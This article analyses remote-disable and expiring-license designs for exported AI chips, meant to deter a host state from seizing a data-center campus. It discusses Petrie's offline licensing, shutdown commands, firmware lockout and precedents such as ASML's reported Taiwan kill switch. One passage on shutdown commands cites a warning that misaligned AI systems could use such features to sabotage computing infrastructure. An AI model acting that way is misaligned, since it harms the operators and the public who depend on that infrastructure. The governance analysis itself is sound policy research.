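# Remote-disable and license-expiry mechanisms for exported AI chips as a deterrent to seizure

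## Why anyone would want a seized AI chip to stop working

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built to train and run AI models. Nvidia and a few other American companies design most of the advanced ones, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of them, and data centers around the world use them. Since 2023, researchers have proposed giving exported accelerators an off-switch that can disable a chip without the consent of whoever possesses it. Most of these proposals are meant to counter smuggling. Seizure is a harder case. It occurs when the government of the country where the chips are located (the host state), or whoever replaces that government, takes physical control of them against the will of their owner, their operator or the government that allowed the export.

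Suppose an American cloud company runs a campus of 100,000 Nvidia H100s in a country that was friendly when the contracts were signed, and the government later sends soldiers to seize the machines. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly raised $6 billion in November 2024 to buy that many H100s, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A campus of that size is plausible, since developers expect one planned in Abu Dhabi to draw 5 gigawatts and take up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, according to Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*.

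The day after a seizure, the host state controls the entire site, including the buildings, power supply, cables, accelerators and, in practice, any technicians who have stayed. The operator still has its passwords and contracts. It can close accounts and perhaps erase data it can still reach, but the state can get around the passwords by installing other software on the servers. The chipmaker has no staff on site, but it keeps the secret key used to sign the software its chips need to start, and it decides who gets repairs, spare parts and next year's models.

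The exporting government has legal authority over the two companies and controls any future shipments, which normally gives it considerable influence. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, describes legal authority over American operators as possibly Washington's second most far-reaching means of influencing AI abroad, after export controls on chip technology, though 52% of the data center value is outside that authority. After a seizure, Washington can still order the operator to shut the campus down, but the operator can't comply because it no longer controls the campus.

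In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave "excludability" as one reason to govern AI through its hardware: a government can keep people away from a chip far more easily than from data or an algorithm. After a seizure, the host state controls who can use the chips. If they have no off-switch, it can run them until they wear out, and the exporter's remaining options are sanctions, a refusal to sell more, or force. An off-switch could make the seized chips useless, and a host state that knew this beforehand might leave the data center alone. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an act by making it unlikely to bring any benefit, as opposed to threatening punishment afterwards.

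A seizure is easiest to recognize when soldiers take the site by force. Lawyers at Quinn Emanuel, an international law firm, warn investors that a host state may act less openly, by changing its tax, energy, data or national-security rules after the money is spent and the asset can't be moved. A seizure could begin this way, and an exporter able to disable the chips remotely would then have to decide when regulation had become seizure.

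### The security features behind the proposals

Every accelerator needs firmware, the low-level software that starts it and runs its basic functions. Whoever can replace the firmware can largely decide what the chip does, so chipmakers protect it with digital signatures. The signer uses a secret number, the private key, to turn a file into a signature. Anyone can use a linked number, the public key, to check that the signature was made from that file with that private key. If a single character of the file changes, the check fails. In a sound scheme, there is no practical way to work out the private key from the public one, so storing the public key on a chip doesn't help someone who seizes the chip to forge a signature.

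Under secure boot, a chip starts only if its firmware has a valid signature from the manufacturer. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) quotes an Nvidia product brief for one version of the H100, in which a separate small device checks the firmware before the processor may boot from it. Old firmware with a flaw that attackers have since found still has a valid signature, so the signature check alone would not block it. Rollback protection blocks it by storing a minimum version number on the chip. That number can only increase, and firmware with a lower number will not load.

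Designers can keep such a number in one-time-writable fuses, microscopic links in the silicon that a chip can burn through once and cannot restore. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest burning them one at a time to keep a count. Fuses suit small numbers that seldom change. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits.

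The last feature is attestation. The chip compiles a report on itself, including facts such as its identity and firmware version, and signs the report with its own private key. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys, so it can confirm remotely that the report came from that chip.

Chipmakers generally built these features to protect a machine's owner from outsiders. In a seizure, the attacker holds the machine and has unlimited, unsupervised access to it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne et al., 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found that leading chips already have much of the needed functionality. It also warned that commercial versions of it are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

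### Three families of off-switch

In the obvious design, a company or government abroad disables the chip by sending it a signed command. The chip works normally until the command arrives, so a host state can keep using it while the campus is disconnected from outside networks.

A chip with an expiring license works only while it has a valid authorization. No message is needed to stop it, so the host state can't keep it running by cutting its network connection. In Petrie's version, the offline license, a signed digital file lets one chip do a fixed amount of work and can be delivered without an internet connection. The authorizer, whose private key signs the licenses, disables the chip by sending no more. The drawbacks are that honest operators must keep renewing and that seized chips keep running until they use up the licenses they already have. O'Gara and colleagues point to a milder commercial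 example, Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a processor.

The chipmaker can also withhold or change the chips' signed software. Withholding updates would work slowly, because the chips would still compute, though they would miss security fixes and might eventually become incompatible with newer programs. The chipmaker could instead release firmware that limits the chips. Nvidia has some experience with such limits, having introduced restrictions on cryptocurrency mining in 2021. But no government that had just seized a campus would install firmware designed to disable its chips, so the restriction would have to be in place before the seizure, or the chips would have to require recent firmware to run.

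Aarne and colleagues proposed a design of that last kind, which falls into two of the families. A hardened security module on each chip would stop the chip from working unless its firmware and, where the exporter required one, its license were up to date.

### Smuggled chips and seized chips

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Such smuggling was possible mainly because neither exporters nor the Commerce Department had a reliable way of knowing who possessed a chip after export, so much of the research on chip mechanisms focuses on locating chips.

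An exporter would not need to investigate to discover a seizure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes data centers of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents as hard to hide and says intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth of that size. The exporter would know the address, the date and, with decent records, the identity number of every chip inside. Deciding to stop issuing licenses is therefore simpler than in a smuggling case, where someone must first notice that chips are missing.

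Some anti-smuggling tools also do not work against seizure. A region lock, for example, disables a chip unless its location is confirmed to be permitted, but seized chips have not moved, so all 100,000 would pass the check.

The number of chips also affects whether an attack is worth its cost. Suppose a laboratory needed $300 million, an invented figure, to find a way round the mechanism. Spread over 2,400 smuggled chips, that is $125,000 each, about twice what xAI's reported budget implies for an H100. For the campus it is only $3,000 a chip, which is worth paying. Costs that recur with every chip do not shrink this way, so Petrie puts most weight on stopping attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. He expects physical attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably at that scale. A smuggler might well give up at that point, but a state has laboratories,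 can conscript engineers, and has all the chips in one place.

Attackers also differ in how much they care about being caught. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from Aarne and colleagues with three settings. In minimally adversarial settings, attackers spend little and fear discovery. In covertly adversarial ones, they spend heavily but still want to avoid being caught. In openly adversarial ones, they spend very heavily and do not care about being caught. Smugglers and cheating companies mostly belong to the first two, and tamper-evident seals are useful against them because an inspector may come. A government that sends soldiers to seize chips is openly adversarial and will not admit inspectors, so seals are of little use against it.

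In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) argues that the hardware should be designed to reveal tampering, on the model of nuclear inspections, rather than to resist it absolutely. That standard seems right for treaties between states that continue to deal with one another, but it is too weak for a seizure, because the exporter already knows about the breach and still needs the chips to stay off.

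The designers of these mechanisms considered theft. Petrie writes that stolen chips "would not function for long", and O'Gara and colleagues recommend licenses for exports to countries where the risk of theft is high. But they discuss theft together with diversion, and say little about a government seizing an entire campus.

### Where the proposals came from

The emphasis on diversion goes back to the official request that prompted much of this work. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, tightened its rules on AI chips and asked the public for technical ways to prevent controlled chips from working together in numbers large enough to train big AI models with worrying capabilities. Its example was a sealed group of up to 256 accelerators that could exchange data with the outside at no more than 1 gigabyte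 per second in at least one direction. Chips with a sufficiently robust limit might be exempted from the controls. The Bureau asked what such designs would cost, how long they would take and whether anyone would buy them. It also invited other hardware proposals for limiting large-scale training, but it did not ask for off-switches.

Two 2024 reports went further. Aarne and colleagues proposed "operating licenses" that a manufacturer or regulator would renew periodically, and estimated that the engineering would take 18 months to four years. As a stopgap, they suggested using firmware updates to add an early form of license to chips already bound for places with a high risk of diversion. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organization, described offline licensing. According to Ansari's summary, a chip in their scheme drops to 1% of its computing performance when its license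 expires.

Petrie then developed the idea into a minimal design that a firmware update could deliver. He openly described the commercial bargain, in which a chipmaker that accepted the mechanism might be allowed to sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise block. By 2025 the idea had appeared in proposals for international institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a signal that participating states would switch off for any diverted batch of chips, a prospect meant to discourage diversion.

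### What exported chips carry today

As of early December 2026, no exported AI chip is publicly known to have an off-switch, and Nvidia has denied that its chips have "kill switches". Petrie infers from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 already has the essential features for licensing, though he could not tell how much secure memory it has to spare for recording used licenses. The mechanism that would combine these features into an off-switch is still missing. Ansari's April 2026 survey classifies both built-in off-switches and remote disablement as "requires R&D", which it defines as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

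Location checks have advanced further. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data center chips must use its Fleet Intelligence system to prove where the hardware is (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*). On-site inspections will back this up, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). The target is again smuggling, according to Morales (2026, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*). Reporting a location does not stop a chip from working, and in August 2026 *The Closing Window* (2026) was still proposing that governments require the next generation of chips to attest to their location in order to function.

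The Thai outlet posttoday reported on December 1, in *NVIDIA เตรียมปรับข้อบังคับชิป พร้อมติดตามตำแหน่งจากระยะไกล* (2026), that Nvidia is preparing to develop a system for shutting chips down remotely, in addition to location tracking. If that is right, it would be a striking change of course for the company. But this is a single report of a plan, and it gives no reason to think that chips already abroad can be switched off.

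## Licenses that expire

In 2024 Petrie designed a minimal offline licensing system that a firmware update could add even to chips already sold. It only turns a chip on or off and does not detect what the chip is computing.

### From start-up to halt

A license in this design is a small file that lists the device ID of the one chip that may use it, a license ID that works as a serial number, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. A clock cycle is one tick of the electrical signal that keeps a processor's circuits in step. The authorizer signs these three fields with its private key and adds the signature to the file.

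When the chip starts, secure boot first confirms that the firmware is genuine. The firmware then looks in the chip's permanent memory for a license and runs four checks:

- The device ID must match the chip's own.
- The license ID must be higher than that of any license the chip has already used.
- The allowance must be a sensible number. A negative one fails, for instance, because careless code can misread a negative number as an enormous positive one.
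- The signature must match the authorizer's public key. That key is part of the firmware, so nobody can substitute another without breaking the chipmaker's signature on the firmware as a whole.

If no license passes, the chip sends an error message, requests more licenses and does no computing until a valid one arrives. If one passes, the firmware records the license's ID as used, then adds its cycles to a meter. The chip then works normally while the meter counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another license. An operator can load several licenses in advance so an honest customer's work doesn't have to stop each time.

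The operator of a site with no network connection could collect its chips' device IDs and email them to the authorizer from another computer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes bringing the licenses back on a physical drive.

### Why a cycle count is not a date

Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 gigahertz (1.7 billion cycles a second) would use them up in about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days.

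That figure isn't in the license, and whoever has the chip can change it. At half the clock speed, the same license lasts 13.6 days, although the chip does no more work in total. A bigger problem is that a license stored in memory doesn't run down until it is used. A host state that seized chips with a month of unused licenses could leave them switched off for a year while it trained staff and gathered data, and still use them for the full month afterward.

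Petrie accepted this because cycles are easy to count. Every AI chip can track them, they correspond closely to time in use, and a chip probably has several clocks whose readings the firmware can compare to detect tampering. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would instead give each chip a budget of arithmetic operations. An operator might prefer that, since an idle chip would use none of its budget. But a host state could also save its budget by leaving chips idle, and the meter would have to count every kind of arithmetic that matters. O'Gara and colleagues list separate counters for floating-point and integer units, both of which can multiply the large grids of numbers that make up AI models.

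A license can have a true expiry date only if the chip can track the date. O'Gara and colleagues describe the part required, a real-time clock that keeps accurate time and resists attempts to slow it down, for example by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply. The clock would also have to keep running while the chip was off, which in practice requires a battery that an attacker can't remove. A firmware update can't add such a clock. Signed messages from the authorizer giving the time wouldn't be enough, because a host state could withhold the later ones, and the chip could then verify only that the current time was no earlier than the time in the last message it had received.

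### Reuse, copying and stockpiling

The easiest way to cheat would be to use one license over and over. Recording the ID of each used license prevents this only if nobody can alter the record. Ordinary flash memory isn't secure enough, because someone with the chip can rewrite it. Signing the record isn't enough either, because an attacker could copy the memory before using a license and restore the copy afterwards, and the old record would still have a valid signature. Petrie therefore prefers a counter that can only go up, like the one firmware rollback protection already uses.

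The device ID stops a copied license from working on other chips, provided that the ID is unique and very hard to change. If a chip had no such ID, the firmware could generate a random one and store it in secure memory.

Stockpiling is harder to stop, since an operator who saves licenses for later breaks none of the four rules. Petrie proposes attestation, in which the authorizer would require a signed report from each chip showing that it had used its earlier licenses before issuing more. If the authorizer allows one spare, it sends license 12 only after the chip reports that it has started on license 11, so the chip can never hold more than the rest of license 11 and the whole of 12.

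This precaution has to work before a seizure, while the operator still wants more licenses. It matters most where a local partner, perhaps a state-owned one, helps run the campus and could quietly build up a reserve. An American operator with no plans to hand over the campus has little reason to build one.

All these defenses assume that nobody has physically altered the meter or kept the counter from advancing, which a state with a good laboratory might attempt. Petrie suggests taking several meter readings and canceling the rest of the license if the readings don't match. The defenses also assume that the authorizer's private key stays secret, since anyone who obtained it could write valid licenses for the whole campus.

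### Counting licenses with fuses

O'Gara and colleagues think license activations are infrequent enough to count with one-time fuses. But if the chip burns one fuse bit for each license, the number of spare bits limits how many licenses it can ever accept.

Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits are spare. At one bit per license, 100 bits would last just over three months with daily licenses, just under two years with weekly ones, and just over eight years with monthly ones. O'Gara and colleagues put the working life of an accelerator at about three years, which would require 156 weekly licenses.

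Restarts also use up bits. In Petrie's basic design, the meter loses its reading when the chip loses power, so the rest of the current license is lost and the chip has to start another. A chip with monthly licenses that restarted every week would burn a bit every week, and its 100 bits would last two years instead of eight.

The ways around this need hardware that existing chips may not have. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving a running count to protected flash memory, perhaps once an hour, with a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the final value when the power fails. Designers of new chips can also provide more bits. Petrie (2025) calculates in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that 2,000 bits would be enough for daily licenses over five years.

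### A fresh request at every start-up

Petrie's 2024 paper describes an alternative for chips without spare secure memory. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a nonce, a random number used only once. The operator sends the request to the authorizer, which signs it and returns it. The chip then runs for a set amount of work before it must make another request. An old license won't work because it was signed for an old nonce. The chip therefore needs no permanent record of past licenses, and the fuse limit no longer applies.

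This looks better than the basic design for a campus at risk of seizure. Nobody can hoard licenses for requests that the chips haven't made yet. A chip also loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off, so an operator with a few minutes' warning could shut down the campus and leave the soldiers seizing it with 100,000 chips that need new authorization to run. In the basic design, the chips would start again on their spare licenses.

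The same property would be a nuisance in normal operation, because after any power failure every chip on the campus would be unable to work until the authorizer replied. Petrie suggests signing requests from approved chips immediately, which would keep the delay short if the authorizer's system and the connection to it were both working. An isolated site would have to carry the requests out and the answers back in, and a chip that restarted in the meantime would need a new answer.

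### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A late renewal would do less harm under the RAND scheme, since an operator whose chips dropped to 1% of performance could still save work and look for the fault. The loss of security is fairly small, because 100,000 chips at 1% do about as much work as 1,000 at full speed. A job that took the full campus one day would take more than three months. Still, 1,000 H100s are a useful research cluster, and could run existing models for a modest number of users indefinitely.

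Nvidia already sells a product that slows down in stages without a license. Its virtual GPU software lets virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a shared server, use its processors. An unlicensed machine starts at full capability. After 20 minutes, programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's computing platform, begin to slow down, and after 24 hours CUDA stops, according to Nvidia's documentation. Nvidia's driver software enforces these limits on the server, so they would not stop a host state that seized the chips and ran them without the virtual GPU product.

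Another variant would require licenses only for large jobs. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), on proposed chips that would enforce rules on their own use, lists a requirement for a "non-expired license" for computations within a certain range of sizes. This would exempt many ordinary customers and suit a regulator worried about large training runs. It would do much less to deter a seizure, because the host state could still use all the chips for smaller jobs, such as running models that others had trained.

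### Intel's experiment with paid features

Intel On Demand is the closest commercial analogue. It let owners of certain Xeon server processors switch on circuits already in the silicon, including ones that speed up data movement and encryption. Customers could pay once for permanent access or pay based on usage (Tom's Hardware, *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*).

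The procedure resembles Petrie's in several ways. An administrator reads the processor's identity number and enters it on a website, which generates an activation key. Lenovo's instructions for its servers say that administrators must install multiple keys in the order they acquired them and then cycle the server's power. They can also upload a report of the processor's state afterwards. As in Petrie's procedure, storage can run short. Lenovo's *Troubleshooting & FAQs* lists an error for a processor without enough memory space for the activation and advises contacting support.

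But a Xeon without a license still worked, minus some extra features. Nobody had to renew a license to keep the machine running, and Intel wasn't trying to keep out a government with its own laboratories. So the product shows that a manufacturer can unlock parts of a processor with chip-specific files, but it provides little evidence of how well such a lock would survive an attack.

Intel's project is more informative about customers. Tom's Hardware reported that many in the server business objected that Intel was charging them twice for circuits they already owned. Intel archived the project's public code on November 10, 2025, according to TechSpot, and appears to have abandoned it, though Ansari's survey still called it "commercially viable" the following April. An AI license would be a greater imposition on customers than Intel's project was, since it could take away functions they had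 already paid for. As compensation, Petrie proposes permission to sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. That would benefit the chipmaker first, and a buyer who could get the chips without licenses would gain nothing from it.

### What a seized campus could do before its licenses ran out

The license window is how long seized chips keep running on licenses they have already received. Suppose each of the campus's 100,000 H100s performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second when training a model, roughly 40% of its peak speed at the 16-bit precision common in such work. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ for each day that the licenses last.

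| License window | Operations by 100,000 chips | How long 100 fuse bits last at this license length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 100 days |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 years |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 8.2 years |

The campus would take 2.9 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. It would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶, the amount above which a 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models. A host state with a one-day window could therefore do about a third of the work needed to reach the European threshold, and one with a 30-day window could just pass the former American one.

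Models trained at those thresholds become less remarkable each year. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that the computing power behind the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the previous decade. A month on the campus would therefore leave a host state further behind the leading models in late 2026 than it would have in 2023. The state would also need working code, prepared data and people who could run the site from the first day, or it would lose much of the window to setup. But if it did finish training a model, it could keep the model file and run it on other chips after these had stopped.

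The table assumes that every chip has just begun a full license and holds no spare licenses. If each chip held one spare, a seven-day license would give a window of up to 14 days and 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A host state that learned the renewal schedule could seize the chips just after new licenses arrived, so the exporter should plan for the longest possible window rather than the average.

Staggering the renewals would roughly halve the work the chips could do after a seizure, without shortening any license. If a seventh of the chips began new weekly licenses each day, and none had spare licenses, the campus would have about three and a half days of computing left on average whenever it was seized. The chips would also stop in groups, so a training run spread over all of them would have to move to fewer machines every day.

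### The price for an honest operator

A stock of licenses that keeps an operator's chips running when deliveries are interrupted also keeps them running after a seizure. The chip cannot distinguish a delay caused by a failure of the authorizer's computers from a decision by the authorizer to send no more licenses.

Weekly licenses for 100,000 chips come to 5.2 million a year, but the routine work need not be heavy because computers can request, sign and install the licenses automatically. Petrie points out that large companies own most AI chips and can manage the reporting. He expects them to find it less intrusive than giving a regulator remote access to monitor and control their machines.

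Failures are the greater concern. Even if 99.99% of renewals succeeded, ten chips on the campus would miss theirs each week, and a few missing chips can hold up a training run that needs thousands to work in step. Nvidia's guide to its existing licenses gives some idea of what might go wrong. It lists known faults in which the software fails to obtain a license because time runs out for processing a response, or in which licensing fails after a routine driver upgrade on a machine that was already licensed.

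An outage that stopped the whole campus would waste about $5.5 million of the chips' working life each day, not counting lost customers. This assumes that the chips last three years and cost $6 billion, the amount xAI reportedly raised for the same number of chips. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licenses that last long enough ("e.g., days") for an operator to restore communication by another route, such as a satellite link or a courier carrying a storage device.

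Daily licenses with no spares therefore seem too fragile for a commercial data center. Monthly licenses would keep chips running through almost any technical failure, but they would also give a host state enough computing for a very large training run. A term of about a week is a more reasonable compromise. In the basic design, weekly licenses would require more than the 100 fuse bits a chip might have, which is another reason to use fresh requests.

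The authorizer could also vary the length of licenses without changing the firmware, since each license specifies its own allowance. It might send a country monthly licenses while relations were good and weekly ones when they worsened. The shorter licenses would not take full effect until the chips had used up the monthly ones already delivered, so the authorizer would have to anticipate trouble several weeks ahead. The host state would also notice the change.

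### Three to six months, in 2024

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a chipmaker could develop a firmware-only proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. He called the estimate rough because chipmakers don't publish the details needed for a firmer one. He was optimistic because Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limits had probably been harder to build, since they had to distinguish one kind of work from another, while a license only has to count cycles and stop the chip. He thought the whole system could be in use within a year.

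Petrie's estimate depended on features that he inferred the H100 already had. Nvidia's product brief lists rollback protection, which has to store the lowest permitted firmware version somewhere that an attacker can't easily change, so Petrie concluded that the product also had secure permanent memory. That inference is sensible, but the memory could be in the separate device that checks the firmware rather than in the accelerator itself, and it might have no room for a license counter.

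Chips already abroad would need the update before a seizure, and their owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to install it, or make installation a condition of favorable treatment in future export applications. Chipmakers could make installation a condition of the warranty. The owner would also have to raise the minimum firmware version and prove it by attestation. Otherwise, anyone with the chip could reinstall the old firmware, which has no license check.

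No chipmaker or laboratory is publicly known to have built a working prototype by early December 2026, more than two years after the estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found firmware-based offline licensing in three of eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Ansari rated licensing that builds on existing commercial security features as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. He put a version that could withstand a state with physical access in the research category. By 2025 Petrie himself was recommending checks throughout the silicon, because a sophisticated attacker might defeat the firmware version at a single point.

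## Remote shutdown commands, firmware lockout and region locks

With expiring licenses, a host state could keep using seized chips for days. A shutdown command could stop them within seconds, and honest operators would have no licenses to renew, but the command would work only if it reached the chips.

### From the sender to the chip

No exported chip is publicly known to have firmware that can carry out a remote shutdown order. Suppose the 100,000 H100s on the seized campus did, and the exporting government wanted to stop them. For each chip, the chipmaker would write a message that names the chip and tells it to halt, add a number that prevents anyone from replaying an old message, and sign it all with a private key. The message would travel over the internet, pass through the campus firewall and reach the server that contains the chip, where software would hand it to the chip. The firmware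 would then check the signature, stop the chip and record the order in permanent memory, so that switching the power off and on would not undo it.

After a seizure, the host state controls every part of that route inside the site. Soldiers can unplug the cables. Engineers who want to stay online can set the firewall to discard messages from the chipmaker, or change the server software to stop passing them on. The chip keeps working if the order never arrives, and the signature doesn't help because it only prevents outsiders from forging orders.

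The chipmaker could try to hide its commands in traffic the host state wants, such as software downloads, but a state can manage without that traffic for a long time. Training needs no outside connection once the data is on site, and the state could offer a finished model to its own ministries over domestic cables.

A radio receiver in each server would not help much either. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, doubt that chips inside data centers could reliably pick up satellite positioning signals, because of the surrounding metal and radio interference. A shutdown signal would face the same obstacles, and the host state could add shielding or disconnect the antennas.

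For these reasons, designers prefer licenses that expire. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes chips with a built-in processor that enforces rules on their use, describes a time-limited license as the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner "ultimately controls what information reaches" the device.

A remote shutdown command could still be useful alongside licenses. If the chips had just begun weekly licenses, a command that reached half of them before soldiers disconnected the network cables would roughly halve the computing power left to the host state. But the feature would create a danger for as long as the chips lasted, because attackers or even misaligned AI systems could use it to sabotage computing infrastructure, as Sastry and colleagues warned. They would limit such features, if anyone builds them at all, to cases such as those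 where speed is particularly valuable. A seizure is such a case, but the command would have only minutes to work.

### The farm machinery of Melitopol

One remote lock seems to have worked on machines that soldiers had taken. In the spring of 2022, Russian troops in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 pieces of farm machinery worth nearly $5 million, emptying a John Deere dealership, according to a CNN report republished by CTV News, *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. They moved some of it more than 700 miles to Chechnya, and people could track it through its GPS equipment. When the harvesters arrived, the thieves couldn't turn them on because they had been locked remotely. According to the trade publication Farm Equipment, the dealership locked them.

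The evidence is thin. CNN relied on one unnamed contact in Melitopol for the details, and later accounts, including one from the German broadcaster DW, repeat CNN's report. The contact did not explain when the lock took effect or how the order reached the machines.

If the story is right, it shows that armed thieves may not think to cut a machine's connection, even when they have several weeks to remove the machinery, as these troops did. A government planning to take a data center would have engineers study the chips first, and it could isolate them more easily because an accelerator receives only what its server passes on, whereas a harvester works outdoors and has its own communications link.

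The lock also failed to prevent the theft, apparently because the thieves learned of it too late. They may later have bypassed it. CNN's contact said they seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to do so, and that the thieves could in any case make some money by selling the harvesters for parts.

### The operator's first minutes

After soldiers arrive at a site, the operator's staff abroad may still control every server there until the soldiers disconnect it. The actions available to the staff during that time don't require a special chip.

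Anyone planning a shutdown first needs to know who can switch off what. In *AI Kill Switches*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues (2026) use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a particular shutdown, who may not own the equipment. They advise policymakers to ask who controls each mechanism and how to contact them. The paper is about dangerous AI incidents rather than seizures, but the problem is similar. The cloud company controls the accounts on a campus, while a local partner may control the electricity, and in a seizure the person at the circuit breakers may be under guard.

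A sensible operator would first revoke the credentials of everyone on site, so that soldiers could not force an employee to log in and copy a model. If the stored models are encrypted, it would then destroy the key, which makes every copy unreadable at once, provided that nobody on site has another copy of the key. Overwriting the models would take longer, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and backups may spread copies over many drives.

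An operator that keeps its keys on a server abroad can suspend them when it suspects a seizure and restore them if the alarm proves false. If the keys are on the campus, the operator must either destroy them, perhaps along with its customers' only copies of their data, or leave them for the host state. Some seizures begin with a tax raid or a regulator's order, and an operator would hesitate to destroy anything in response to those.

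The operator would then power the servers down. A model in use normally sits unencrypted in the accelerators' memory, so erasing a key does not protect it there, but cutting the power clears that memory. Under the licensing design in which chips make a new request at every start-up, cutting the power also cancels their remaining allowance.

| Emergency action | What it stops | What the host state would do next |
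|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Logins to the operator's systems | Install its own software on the servers |
| Suspend or destroy encryption keys | Access to stored models and data | Bring in other models and data |
| Power the servers down | All computing, until someone restarts it | Switch the servers back on |

All three actions disable the operator's service but leave the chips in working order. Blocking a stolen mobile phone has a similar effect. IAPS describes the registers that let networks refuse connections to phones reported stolen. The thief cannot make calls on those networks but still has a working pocket computer. A government with a data center is better placed than the thief because it can build its own network.

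How much the operator can save therefore depends on what the host state wants. If it wants the company's unreleased models, a well-rehearsed operator could deny it most of their value within a few minutes. A state that wants computing power would be delayed only by the days or weeks needed to install new software, after which it could use 100,000 accelerators.

### Firmware lockout

Secure boot lets the chipmaker block firmware it has not signed, but gives it no way to revoke firmware it has already signed. In an ordinary signing scheme, signatures do not expire, and the same signed file works on every chip of a given model. The host state would find copies of the file throughout the campus and could get more from any other customer.

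A restrictive update, if installed, could add a license check, lower the clock speed or limit the links between chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap, which only a trusted authority could change, on the number of other chips an accelerator may exchange data with. A low enough cap would split the campus into thousands of small clusters, which could still run many existing models but would struggle to train a large new one together. The update could also raise the minimum firmware version to prevent anyone from reinstalling older firmware.

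But whoever has the chips has the advantage, because the server administrator decides when to install an update, and the higher minimum firmware version takes effect only after the chip accepts it. A host state that declines the update keeps both the old firmware and the old minimum. It will miss later security fixes, but it needs them less on a campus cut off from the outside world.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests giving the rules in a chip's firmware a fixed lifespan, after which the chip would stop working or fall back on a simple, restrictive set of rules. A host state could then refuse updates only until the current rules expired. This works like an offline license but is harder to renew often, because operators test new firmware before trusting thousands of machines to it and would resist weekly replacements. A lifespan of six months, however, would give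 a host state six months of computing.

Expiry also depends on rollback protection, since an attacker could otherwise avoid it by restoring firmware that has no expiry rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the H100's current rollback protection is probably not secure enough and that adequate protection could require new chips.

Nvidia already enforces the licenses for its virtual GPU software through a license server, which either Nvidia hosts or the customer installs on its own premises. A host state that seized a campus would also have any local server. If the campus relied on Nvidia's server, the company could refuse to renew the licenses, but the state could still run the chips without the virtual GPU software.

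### ASML's machines in Taiwan

A manufacturer has more power over equipment that needs constant attention. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest transistors on advanced chips. ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the machines in Taiwan if China invades, according to Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024), which cites people familiar with the matter. ASML reportedly reassured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines remotely.

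Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* gives a fuller account, linking the shut-off to the regular servicing and updates that each machine needs. The sources added that the machines soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. The Dutch government had also run simulations of an invasion. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, had hinted at something similar when he told CNN that a military invasion would make the company's factory "non-operable".

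This is the closest precedent for deterring a seizure by threatening to disable what would be seized. Officials worried about losing strategic hardware to an invader, and the manufacturer told them it could make the hardware useless. The reports offer little evidence that the plan would work. Their sources were anonymous and did not explain how a remote command would arrive if the invader had cut Taiwan's connections. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

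For ASML that gap may not matter, because an invader who blocked the command would still need spare parts. Captured staff might be able to help with some routine maintenance, since ASML lets certain customers do part of it, but they could not make the parts.

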